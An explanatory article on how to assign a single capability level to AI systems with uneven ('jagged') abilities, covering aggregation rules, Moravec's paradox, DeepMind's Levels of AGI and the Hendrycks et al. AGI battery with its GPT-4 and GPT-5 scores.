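# Placing an AI system on a single capability level when its abilities are uneven

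## What a capability tier is and why uneven abilities make placement hard

A capability tier, or level, is one step on an ordered scale for rating whole AI systems. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI is one such scale. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that matches human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks, although definitions differ on which tasks, how many tasks and which humans. These scales serve people who want a short answer to how far AI has come, because a tier puts one label on a system that can do thousands of different things.

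A single capability label causes trouble because AI systems are not equally good at everything. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models (the most advanced of their time) that perform at expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. This unevenness, relative to the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, is usually called jaggedness.

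### From many scores to one tier

Placement starts from a capability profile, the list of a system's separate scores. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each of several AI systems. Language and semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings) are among the strongest. Object permanence, which human infants acquire, is among the weakest. It is the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight.

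Turning a profile into a tier requires three choices. The first is the task battery, the fixed set of tests whose results count. The second is the reference group, the people the system is compared with, who may be all adults, educated adults or experts. The third is the aggregation rule, which turns the many scores into one result. Every placement involves all three, even an informal one. A person who tries a chatbot for an afternoon and calls it "about as good as a graduate student" has made these choices without writing them down.

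An invented system shows how much hangs on them. It takes five tests, with all adults as the reference group, and its scores stand at the 99th, 95th, 60th, 30th and 5th percentile. (At the 95th percentile it does better than 95% of adults.) Four common rules then give these results:

| Aggregation rule | Result | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five percentiles | 57.8 | A little above the average adult |
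| Median | 60 | A little above the average adult |
| Majority of tasks at or above the 50th percentile | 3 of 5 | Passes as average or better |
| Minimum | 5 | Near-novice |

Every row describes the same system and the arithmetic is correct throughout, but the system's level depends on the rule. Under an average or a majority rule, it is average or better. Under a floor rule, which sets a system's level by its weakest required ability, it is close to a novice.

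The rules differ in compensability, the degree to which a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another. Under the mean, the 99 offsets the 5, while the floor rule allows no compensation. The majority rule ignores how far a score lies from the pass mark, so if the 99 and the 95 both fell to 51, the system would still pass three tasks of five, even though its mean would drop to 39.4.

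No placement rule is correct for every purpose. A firm that can hand the weak task to an employee loses little from the weakness, so it may care only about a high average. A system that has to finish a long job alone needs every ability the job requires, and lacking one can stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that simple errors can derail AI systems in the middle of multi-step projects. But a floor rule becomes harsher as tasks are added, because a new task can lower the minimum score but never raise it. A tester who keeps adding tasks will push nearly any system, or nearly any person, toward the bottom.

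The choice of tasks in the battery also changes the results of the other rules. Without its weakest task, the invented system's mean rises from 57.8 to 71. Without its strongest task, the mean falls to 47.5 and the system passes only two of the remaining four tasks, which is no longer a majority. Two honest researchers who disagree about what matters could produce such shifts by each leaving out a different task.

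Morris and colleagues single out two possible reference groups, a representative sample of all adults and a sample of experts. They consider comparison with experts particularly useful for practical skills with safety or economic implications. The two groups can differ enormously in skill. An adult at the 60th percentile for reading chest X-rays, for example, is still far worse than a radiologist. Suppose the invented system's third task is of this kind. A score at the 60th percentile of adults would fall well below the midpoint for experts, so the system would pass at most two of the five tasks and no longer a majority, even though its abilities had not changed.

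### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this unevenness in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, before the current word for it was in use. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old remained difficult or impossible for them. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has had a very long time to refine seeing and moving, so these skills feel effortless even though they are intricate, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and seems hard only because people are not yet good at it.

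*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares two tasks. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at drawing the boxes until the 2010s. Erdil's general claim, which is milder than Moravec's, is that how hard a task is for humans correlates at best weakly with how hard it is for AI.

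The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), an essay on the site AI as Normal Technology. He writes that nobody has tested it, and that a test would need a sample of all tasks, not only those that AI researchers find interesting. Huge numbers of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers seldom discuss either group. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ, and looking only at those almost guarantees a negative correlation between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for machines. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning made it work around 2012 and people stopped citing it.

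This seems a good objection to the paradox as a law, but it does not justify placing a system on a single tier. A single tier works only if how hard a task is for humans reliably predicts how hard it is for machines, and Narayanan thinks no simple rule of that sort exists. His point about selection also applies to test batteries, because a battery made of tasks that researchers find interesting will tend to make a system look more uneven than a broader sample would.

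The word "jagged" owes much of its popularity to an experiment with management consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, reported the experiment, first as a Harvard Business School working paper in September 2023 and then in *Organization Science* in 2026. The 758 participants, all from the Boston Consulting Group, first did a task without AI to provide a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to have no AI, access to GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), or access to GPT-4 and a short course on how to prompt it.

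There were two separate sets of work. In one, 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch, in 18 small tasks. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders scored quality from 1 to 10, and the mean went from 4.38 without AI to 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the course. That is a gain of about 32%. (Ethan Mollick's earlier post *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, on his site One Useful Thing, gave 40%, a figure that still circulates.)

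The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. The right answer depended on details in interview notes from company insiders, although the spreadsheet looked complete. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the course. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even the wrong ones.

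The researchers pretested their tasks and chose the brand case because GPT-4 handled it badly, so the result shows that such tasks existed in 2023 but not how common they were. The experiment also measured people working with GPT-4, not GPT-4 alone, so it doesn't provide a capability profile of the model. The consultants' misjudgment is still relevant to placement. They were professionals doing familiar work, yet they relied on the model where it was weak. If experts cannot tell from a task's apparent difficulty whether the model will do it well, a tester who chooses test tasks by intuition cannot tell either.

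Variants of the term followed. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a system that is very good on average but still hard to use, because its errors cluster in places the user cannot see in advance. Gans credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026).

Current systems are still uneven, but their strengths and weaknesses have changed. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) compares six frontier models on visual tasks, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra beats specialist software by 10.7 points at detecting objects and by 4.3 points at segmentation (tracing objects' outlines). Both tasks resemble Erdil's cat task. The frontier models remain further from human performance on purely visual logic problems than on problems that mix images with mathematical or scientific knowledge.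 Perception, the classic weakness, is now a strength, so a test battery designed around the weaknesses of 2010 would miss the present ones.

Placing a system in a tier requires all the scores to come from that system, and a famous example of uneven abilities may not meet this requirement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that AI models can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still cannot reliably tell the time. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal score, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right about half the time, against 90.1% for people. That model may not be Gemini Deep Think, so the contrast may describe AI as a field rather than any single system.

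### Why one number works tolerably for people

Morris and colleagues note that people's abilities are uneven too, so they use groups of people as the baseline and count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the human ones. Despite this unevenness, schools and employers have long rated people with single numbers, which have been of some use.

They work because human abilities are positively correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who got good grades in one subject tended to get good grades in others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* notes that researchers have replicated it many times across cultures and populations. A single statistical factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual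 Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. *What Can We Learn from "Not Much More than g"?* explains that when all the tests correlate positively with one another, each also correlates positively with the composite that captures the most variance. Swapping one reasonable test for another should therefore not change the ranking of people very much.

Suppose, for example, that two tests correlate at 0.5 and that scores follow a bell curve. A person at the 99th percentile on one test then has an expected score near the 88th percentile on the other, and a chance of roughly 1 in 1,700 of scoring at or below the 5th, so the invented system's combination of 99th and 5th percentile scores would be rare in a person. If the tests were uncorrelated, the best guess for the other score would be the 50th percentile, and the chance of scoring at or below the 5th would be 1 in 20.

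A single number predicts a person's untested abilities tolerably well, but it can be wrong. About half of the variance lies outside *g*, and *g versus c* points out that the correlation tables behind real intelligence tests often contain low, zero and even negative values.

Psychologists found the positive manifold in differences among people, so it does not justify assuming that a machine good at one task will be good at others. A pocket calculator, for example, outdoes everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

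The explanations for why human test scores correlate do not automatically apply to AI systems either. One common view is that a general mental ability drives performance on all tests. In a rival account, the sampling model, any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, and *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes how that overlap alone would produce the correlations. In both accounts, the correlations depend on how human minds arrive at their answers. An AI system that arrives at the same answers in a different way may have none of that overlap.

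There is some evidence that AI systems do take other routes. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* trained neural networks on a task whose underlying layer was known exactly. The networks acquired only a jagged version of that layer, which explained part of their failures on the task. Narayanan suggests another possible cause, which is that AI becomes very good where it can get immediate and accurate feedback on millions of attempts, as it can in chess but not for legal arguments. If he is right, a system's strengths depend on where such feedback is available, and this has little to do with which abilities go together in people. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) concludes that human intuitions about how an AI system's behavior will carry over from one task to another are badly off.

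Machine abilities may still be related to each other, but whether they are has to be measured, as it does in other animals. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* tested this in birds. Attempts to compute the generality of AI models, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, depend on the answer. Even a strong correlation across models would solve only part of the placement problem. It would mean that models that beat others at one task tend to beat them at the rest, but every model could still be at the 99th human percentile on one task and the 5th on another.

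Suppose the invented system is given a sixth task. For a person whose scores averaged 57.8, somewhere near the middle would be a sensible guess. But the system's five scores range from 5 to 99, so their average gives no good reason to expect a sixth score near the middle.

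## ChatGPT as Emerging AGI: Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AI systems and put ChatGPT at level 1 of 5 (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, *Position: Levels of AGI*). The scale was meant to work like the levels of driving automation, which give people a shared way to discuss self-driving cars. Its two dimensions are performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

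| Level | Performance required | Examples of narrow systems | Examples of general systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; language models on some tasks | None yet |
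| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

Bard was Google's chatbot, and Llama 2 is a language model from Meta. DALL-E 2 generates images, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Stockfish plays chess. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones, which involve managing its own abilities, such as learning a new skill or asking for help when needed.

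The authors derived the scale from six principles, each of which affects the level a system is given. A system is judged by what it can do, so it need not think as people do or be conscious. Both breadth and quality matter, so the authors rejected an argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that the breadth of language models already made them AGI. In their view, a model that writes code or does maths but is not reliably correct falls short. Physical skills can make a system more general, but AGI does not require them. A system's abilities must be demonstrated, but it need not be deployed. The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically.

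The sixth principle is to describe a path to AGI instead of a single endpoint, so that rival definitions can be placed on the same scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition corresponds to Emerging AGI. OpenAI's definition, under which AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, fits Virtuoso better. "Levels of AGI" describes Competent AGI as the closest match to many of the older definitions. Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore have different levels in mind.

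### What the placements rest on

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues estimated that the leading language models were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including maths and tasks that depend on getting facts right. They rated the models Emerging overall because most tasks were at that level. They report no tests of their own on ChatGPT. They call their classifications approximate and say that unambiguous classification will need a standardized benchmark, which they did not build. Morris (2024), in *Levels of AGI*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, likewise writes that the table "attempts to classify" the systems.

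The estimate seems reasonable for 2023, but it would be hard to check because the table names a product, ChatGPT, that has run on several different models. The Decoder, a news site, took the placement to cover GPT-4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, restated it as covering "ChatGPT4.5", although OpenAI released GPT-4.5 more than a year after the scale first appeared. The argument for putting ChatGPT in the general column also has a gap. That column requires metacognitive ability, but the passage that places ChatGPT there covers essays, code, maths and facts, and no metacognitive task.

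"Levels of AGI" does give a reason for rating DALL-E 2 Expert, which is that it produces better images than most people can draw. That reason doesn't fit the level, because Expert means the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Most people are not skilled at drawing, so a system could beat most of them and still be worse than the average illustrator.

"Levels of AGI" adds that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent (level 2) in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best results. This is in tension with the paper's principle that a demonstration is enough, which would keep DALL-E 2 at level 3. But the paper also calls for benchmarks that approximate performance in real use, and DALL-E 2 might drop to level 2 on such a benchmark.

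The placements at narrow level 5 have better support. AlphaFold does one task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and "Levels of AGI" cites published papers on the system to support the statement that it does this better than the world's top scientists. Stockfish has a public record of games. With only one task, there are no scores to combine, so people can dispute only the test and the reference group, not the aggregation rule. The placements still involve some judgment. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion and AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players, yet both are at level 4, perhaps because each lost at least one game of its match.

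### How many tasks are "most"?

A general system has many scores, and its level depends on how many tasks it must pass. Morris and colleagues describe this requirement in several ways in the same paper. They define a level as the "minimum performance over most tasks". For testing, they write that a system can be assumed to have a level for practical purposes if it passes "the majority" of a future benchmark at that level. A few lines later, they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. They also think that finding tasks people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that it is not an AGI at a given level.

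These answers give the same result for a system that passes nearly every task or almost none, but not for systems in between. A system that is Competent on 60 tasks out of 100 is a Competent AGI if a majority is enough, but not if the bar is 90%. It also fails if the other 40 include things that most people can do, as they almost certainly would. "Levels of AGI" gives 90% only as an example of a rule it stops short of setting, and it calls the right proportion an open research question.

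*Levels of AGI* also leaves the set of test tasks open. It suggests that they cover language, maths, spatial and social reasoning, learning and creativity, and raises but does not answer the question of whether some should be compulsory. Because nobody can list everything a general system might do, it proposes a living benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. Added tasks could then lower the level of a system that has not changed. The paper argues that at some point the remaining failures will be too specialized or atypical to matter. That seems right for a system near the top of the scale, but current systems still fail at ordinary tasks.

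The third gap concerns whether the people in the comparison should have their tools. For a self-driving car, "Levels of AGI" suggests that the fairer comparison may be a driver with modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative. It adds that the answer may differ from task to task.

### The floor reading of 2026

In their January 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues state the rule differently, writing that the "floor level of general capability" determines a system's level. They cite the Levels of AGI framework for this rule without mentioning the difference. Only Morris and Allan Dafoe are authors of both papers.

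It isn't entirely clear what the authors mean by the floor. In most passages it seems to be a system's weakest skill. They write of a floor across all skills, and they argue that a system probably needs some minimal memory or planning ability to have much impact, however good it is at maths. But they once describe the floor as a baseline that exists despite "lagging valleys of lower performance", which suggests that some abilities may lie below it. They don't give a formula for the floor, though they do give one for jaggedness.

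If the floor is a system's weakest skill, it can give a different level from "most tasks", as the authors' own examples show. To illustrate their method in 2026, they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, with people on two tests. Assuming that human scores follow a bell curve, the model stood at about the 98th percentile in competition maths but only the 15th on visual puzzles. Short essays can serve as a third task, since *Levels of AGI* had already rated language models Competent at them in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro is then Competent or better on two of the three tasks, which makes it Competent overall by the "most tasks" rule but Emerging at best by its weakest skill.

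Three tasks are far too few to place a real model, and the authors offered the two scores only to show how a calculation works. But the example shows that the rules can give different levels. ChatGPT's 2023 ratings could not show this, because the authors rated it Emerging on most tasks and no lower on any, so both rules put it at level 1.

The rules differ in the share of tasks a system must pass to reach a level. Suppose its scores on 100 tasks are sorted from best to worst. The 51st score sets its level if it must pass a bare majority, the 90th if it must pass 90%, and the 100th under a strict floor, which requires it to pass every task. The "very high percentage" of 2023 is therefore much closer to a floor than to a majority. The authors may have meant this all along, in which case the wording about a majority was too loose.

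A strict floor can also leave a system without a level. Level 1 starts at the ability of an unskilled person, and level 0 is for things that are not AI, so a language model that does worse than an unskilled person at even one required task fits neither.

The floor can also stay the same while a system changes enormously. Morris and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that highly jagged systems could change society in major ways long before the floor reaches AGI. In 2023, they had asked developers to publish the mixture of levels alongside each model. If developers did so, readers could apply whichever rule they preferred.

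### Placing newer models

In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd considers models from 2026 such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. He reports that a 2025 update of the DeepMind paper kept current AI at Emerging, and he agrees with that rating. He still considers the models superhuman at reading text and recalling information, and expert-level at coding tasks that take several hours and at maths and science questions with known answers.

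But he thinks nearly anyone could beat them at running a project that lasts several days, such as hiring and supervising someone to decorate a bathroom. They often fail at simple web navigation. They do badly when someone tries to scam them, cannot learn from experience over long periods, and are poor at judging how confident to be in a statement. Todd adds that they cannot match children at Pokémon.

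This list of failures keeps the models at level 1 only under some rules for assigning levels. A handful of failures at ordinary tasks is enough if such failures rule out a higher level, or if the weakest skill determines the level. If performance on a majority of tasks determines it, the list doesn't settle the question, because Todd also lists substantial strengths and doesn't count the tasks on either side. His "emerging" is best read as a rating under a demanding rule.

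Other writers have read different levels from the same table. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of AGI. The table lists language models as Competent Narrow AI for a subset of tasks, but it also lists them as Emerging AGI. A system with uneven abilities can occupy two cells, one for its better tasks and one for its overall level, so citing only one leaves out part of its placement.

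*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which the advisory firm Forrester published after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, uses "competent" in a different sense from level 2 of the DeepMind scale. On Forrester's scale, "competent" is the first of four stages, and a system at that stage works within a specific domain under close supervision. On the DeepMind scale, a system confined to one domain is narrow, whatever its level of performance.

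### Objections to the scale

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, but DeepMind's table has only two columns for it. Their own scale runs from G.0 to G.5. They place AlphaGo at G.1 because it plays one game, and a Waymo self-driving car at G.2 because it handles a group of related driving tasks. They place ChatGPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3, the level for systems that handle several domains but not yet most of them. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) keeps DeepMind's table but adds a column between narrow and general for systems such as the medical model Med-Gemini.

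Morris and colleagues could answer that they already define generality as a range of tasks, and that the two columns are only a simplification. Finer steps would help, but we would still need to decide what counts as success. For example, if ChatGPT does not succeed in a majority of domains, it is hard to see how it could have reached even Emerging over most tasks, unless Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define success as more than an unskilled person could manage.

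A more serious objection is that the scale switches reference groups between levels 1 and 2. Level 1 (Emerging) compares a system with unskilled people. Level 2 and above compare it with adults who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means people who are literate and fluent in English. As a result, the Emerging level covers a very wide range of ability for some tasks and a very narrow range for others. A system slightly better than a layperson at reading chest X-rays is Emerging, and so is one that beats 49% of radiologists. For everyday conversation, where nearly every adult is skilled, the thresholds for levels 1 and 2 are almost the same.

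The switch also makes Competent AGI harder to reach than its name suggests, because each task is judged against people skilled at that task. A system that covers a wide range of professional work would have to match the median translator at translation, the median programmer at programming and the median radiologist at reading X-rays, which no single person can do. Yet "Levels of AGI" presents Competent AGI as the closest match for older definitions, such as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

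Todd defends the comparison with skilled people by pointing out that employers fill most jobs with specialists, so beating randomly selected humans is not very interesting. This is a good reason to use skilled adults for questions about work. The comparison with unskilled adults at level 1 is also practical, since a system that loses to every skilled adult has no useful percentile among them. However, the distance from level 1 to level 2 still differs between tasks, and an overall level combines many tasks.

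Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and co-author of the 2023 paper, has since used a different scale. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, his minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most humans typically perform, and full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including new scientific theories. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes Legg defining AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that humans can typically do. Marcus complains that this definition moves the goalposts dramatically from what the two had discussed in public the year before.

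Legg's definition sets a lower bar than Competent AGI by comparing AI with typical people rather than skilled ones, but a higher bar by requiring "virtually all" tasks rather than "most". A model with the weaknesses Todd lists would fail it, however good its results in maths and coding. Marcus's complaint is fair about the reference group, but the change does not simply make AGI easier to declare.

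*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and rejects human comparison as a definition of AGI. It argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ by culture, education and access to tools, and that people are not general in any formal sense because they fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines. This is a strong argument against using "human-level" as a mathematical definition, but a placement scale only needs a stated group of people doing stated tasks under stated conditions. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes stating these the practical test for any definition of AGI, and lists which humans, which tasks and what "conditions of access and effort" as parameters that definitions tend to hide.

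Those conditions can matter as much as the choice of people. A reader commented under Todd's essay that an expert is far better at maths with pencil and paper than without, and substantially better again with the software Mathematica.

Google DeepMind has since proposed answers to some of these questions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework built on ten cognitive faculties. It would test the whole AI system, including its built-in tools, and give people the same instructions and access to external tools as the system. The reference group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which matches neither the unskilled people of level 1 nor the skilled adults of the levels above. A system at the median of this group could fall anywhere below the median of skilled adults on a specialist task, so its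 score would not translate directly into a level on the 2023 scale.

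## GPT-5 at 57 percent: a battery taken from human intelligence testing

Google DeepMind's scale does not specify which tasks to test. In October 2025, 33 researchers proposed a set of tasks in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) and used it to score two OpenAI models. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57%. The paper defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth, so the definition has the same two dimensions as DeepMind's table. A system receives a percentage instead of a level, and it has to reach 100% to count as AGI.

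*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without drawing on research into human intelligence tests. This battery is an exception. Its 33 authors include AI researchers such as Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio, and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities) who helped develop the theory behind the battery.

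### Ten abilities, ten points each

That theory is Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It grew out of more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Suppose people who remember long strings of digits also tend to remember long lists of words, but are no better than others at judging musical pitch. Factor analysis would group the two memory tests together, separately from the pitch test. Psychologists treat each group as evidence of an underlying ability. The theory divides broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, into narrow ones, such as working out a rule from examples. Since the late 1990s, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at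 a time have moved toward this model.

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten parts worth 10 percentage points each. Most parts correspond to one broad ability, but general knowledge merges two and speed draws on three. They left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors.

| Part | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
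| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what was recently learned | 0 | 0 |
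| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and videos | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues weight all parts of the battery equally and stay neutral about which abilities matter most. They don't give reasoning more weight because, although people who do well on reasoning tests tend to do well on other mental tests, this correlation may not hold for AI systems.

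GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, and 12 of them came from handling images and sound: 4 in visual processing, 6 in auditory processing and 2 in working memory. Under the paper's scoring, GPT-4 could do neither. Those 12 points reflect new kinds of input and output. They are real progress in breadth but little evidence of whether the model became better at what it already did.

### Why GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics

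Mathematics has five areas worth 2 points each: arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A system earns 1 point in an area for rudimentary ability and 2 for proficiency. In arithmetic, rudimentary ability means calculating with numbers of up to five digits. Proficiency means solving simple word problems, such as working out how many pens someone has after buying several bags of them.

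The difference in difficulty between levels is larger in other areas. Rudimentary algebra and geometry are at the level of the SAT, the American college admission test, while proficiency means solving problems from school mathematics competitions. One of the harder sample problems in probability concerns a plane with 10 seats and 12 reservations. Seven passengers will certainly come, and each of the other five has a 50% chance of coming. The flight is overbooked if at least four of those five come, which has a probability of 6/32, or about 19%.

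For three of the areas, the battery specifies a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a pass mark. A model earns both arithmetic points if it scores above 95% on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, has not memorized the answers, and still succeeds when the questions change slightly. Similar rules apply to algebra and geometry. For probability and calculus, the battery provides only sample problems, and the grader has to judge.

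GPT-4 earned both points in arithmetic, one each in algebra and probability, and none in geometry or calculus. GPT-5 earned all ten points. The tasks suit a language model because each problem is fully stated in writing and the general methods appear many times in the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues also attribute the models' strength in mathematics, reading and general knowledge to vast training data.

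Ten points is also the most that mathematics can contribute. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an essay by one of the 33 authors and a collaborator, note that the best language models had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is far above the level needed for full marks on the battery, and the extra ability adds nothing to the total. The cap limits compensability, because exceptional ability in one part can offset a failure in another by no more than the 10 points that proficiency would have earned.

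### Why GPT-5 gets nothing for long-term memory storage

This part tests whether a system can learn something new and remember it later. Linking unrelated pieces of information is worth 4 points. Remembering the gist of stories and events is worth 3, as is reproducing something exactly.

In one sample task, the tester introduces several fictional people, each with an age, a job and a hobby. After the system has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester asks which person is the botanist. In other tasks, the system must recall the plot of a 3,000-word story, repeat a phone number, or encrypt a message with an invented cipher that it learned two days earlier. A system can also earn a point by following a user's preferences, such as how to sign off emails, after a week's worth of experiences and without a reminder.

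The tester must ask the questions in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. GPT-5 cannot pass under these conditions. Its training is finished, so conversations do not change the model. What a user tells it stays in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which is empty at the start of a new session. The test requires a new session because a long context window can make a model look as if it has a long-term memory.

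GPT-5 therefore loses all ten points for a single reason. A model that keeps nothing between sessions fails every memory task, whereas in mathematics a model can be good at arithmetic and bad at geometry, as GPT-4 was. The zero also depends on what counts as part of the system. ChatGPT can save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, and the battery doesn't specify whether such a feature is an external tool. If a grader treated it as part of the system, GPT-5 could probably earn a point or two, most easily for remembering preferences.

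### What a zero hides

Elsewhere in the battery, a zero may only mean that a model missed a pass mark. GPT-5 got 0 of 2 points for visual reasoning, which requires a score above 80% on each of five benchmarks. Khoja and Hiscott report that it scored 70.8% on part of one of them, SPACE, which tests spatial reasoning. People averaged 88.9%, and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o got 43.8%. GPT-5 closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and people on these tasks but earned no points for it.

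Much the same happened on MindCube, a test of remembering where things are in a space. GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, but the pass mark is 90%. To earn the 4 points for not making things up, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%.

Pass marks also make the total jump, so a small improvement can raise it more than a large one. In visual perception, a system gets 2 points for being proficient at one of five tasks and 4 for being proficient at all five. A model proficient at four tasks therefore scores the same as a model proficient at one, and gains 2 points when it becomes proficient at the fifth.

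### Who counts as a well-educated adult

The pass marks are set at different levels of human ability. For most speed tasks and for fluency tasks, such as listing uses for a pencil in a minute, the standard is an average or typical well-educated adult. Science and history require the top grade in Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of secondary school. That grade often puts a student at about the 80th percentile of test-takers or higher. Full marks for induction require the 90th percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes.

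Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree is not enough to reach it. Someone at the 80th percentile on Raven's matrices would get 2 of the 4 points for induction, the same as GPT-5. Many well-educated adults would also lose points on competition algebra or on telling a dissonant chord from a harmonious one.

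By definition, the AI must match a well-educated adult, but a score of 100% requires something close to an adult who excels in every area. The paper reports no total for any human, so nobody knows what a well-educated adult would score. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean "57% of a graduate", and a system could match many graduates overall while still scoring below 100%.

### A specification that people score by hand

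Hendrycks and colleagues describe their battery as a specification of tasks and stress that it is not a dataset or an automatic test. Anyone can try the tasks on a model and judge the answers, with the help of the best benchmarks available at the time. Passing a named benchmark is usually necessary but not sufficient to earn the points. A grader may still withhold them if, for example, the model fails when the same question is rephrased.

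Companies sometimes train models on material very similar to a well-known test, which raises the score without improving the ability it measures. This is harder to do when the grader can change the questions or switch to a new benchmark.

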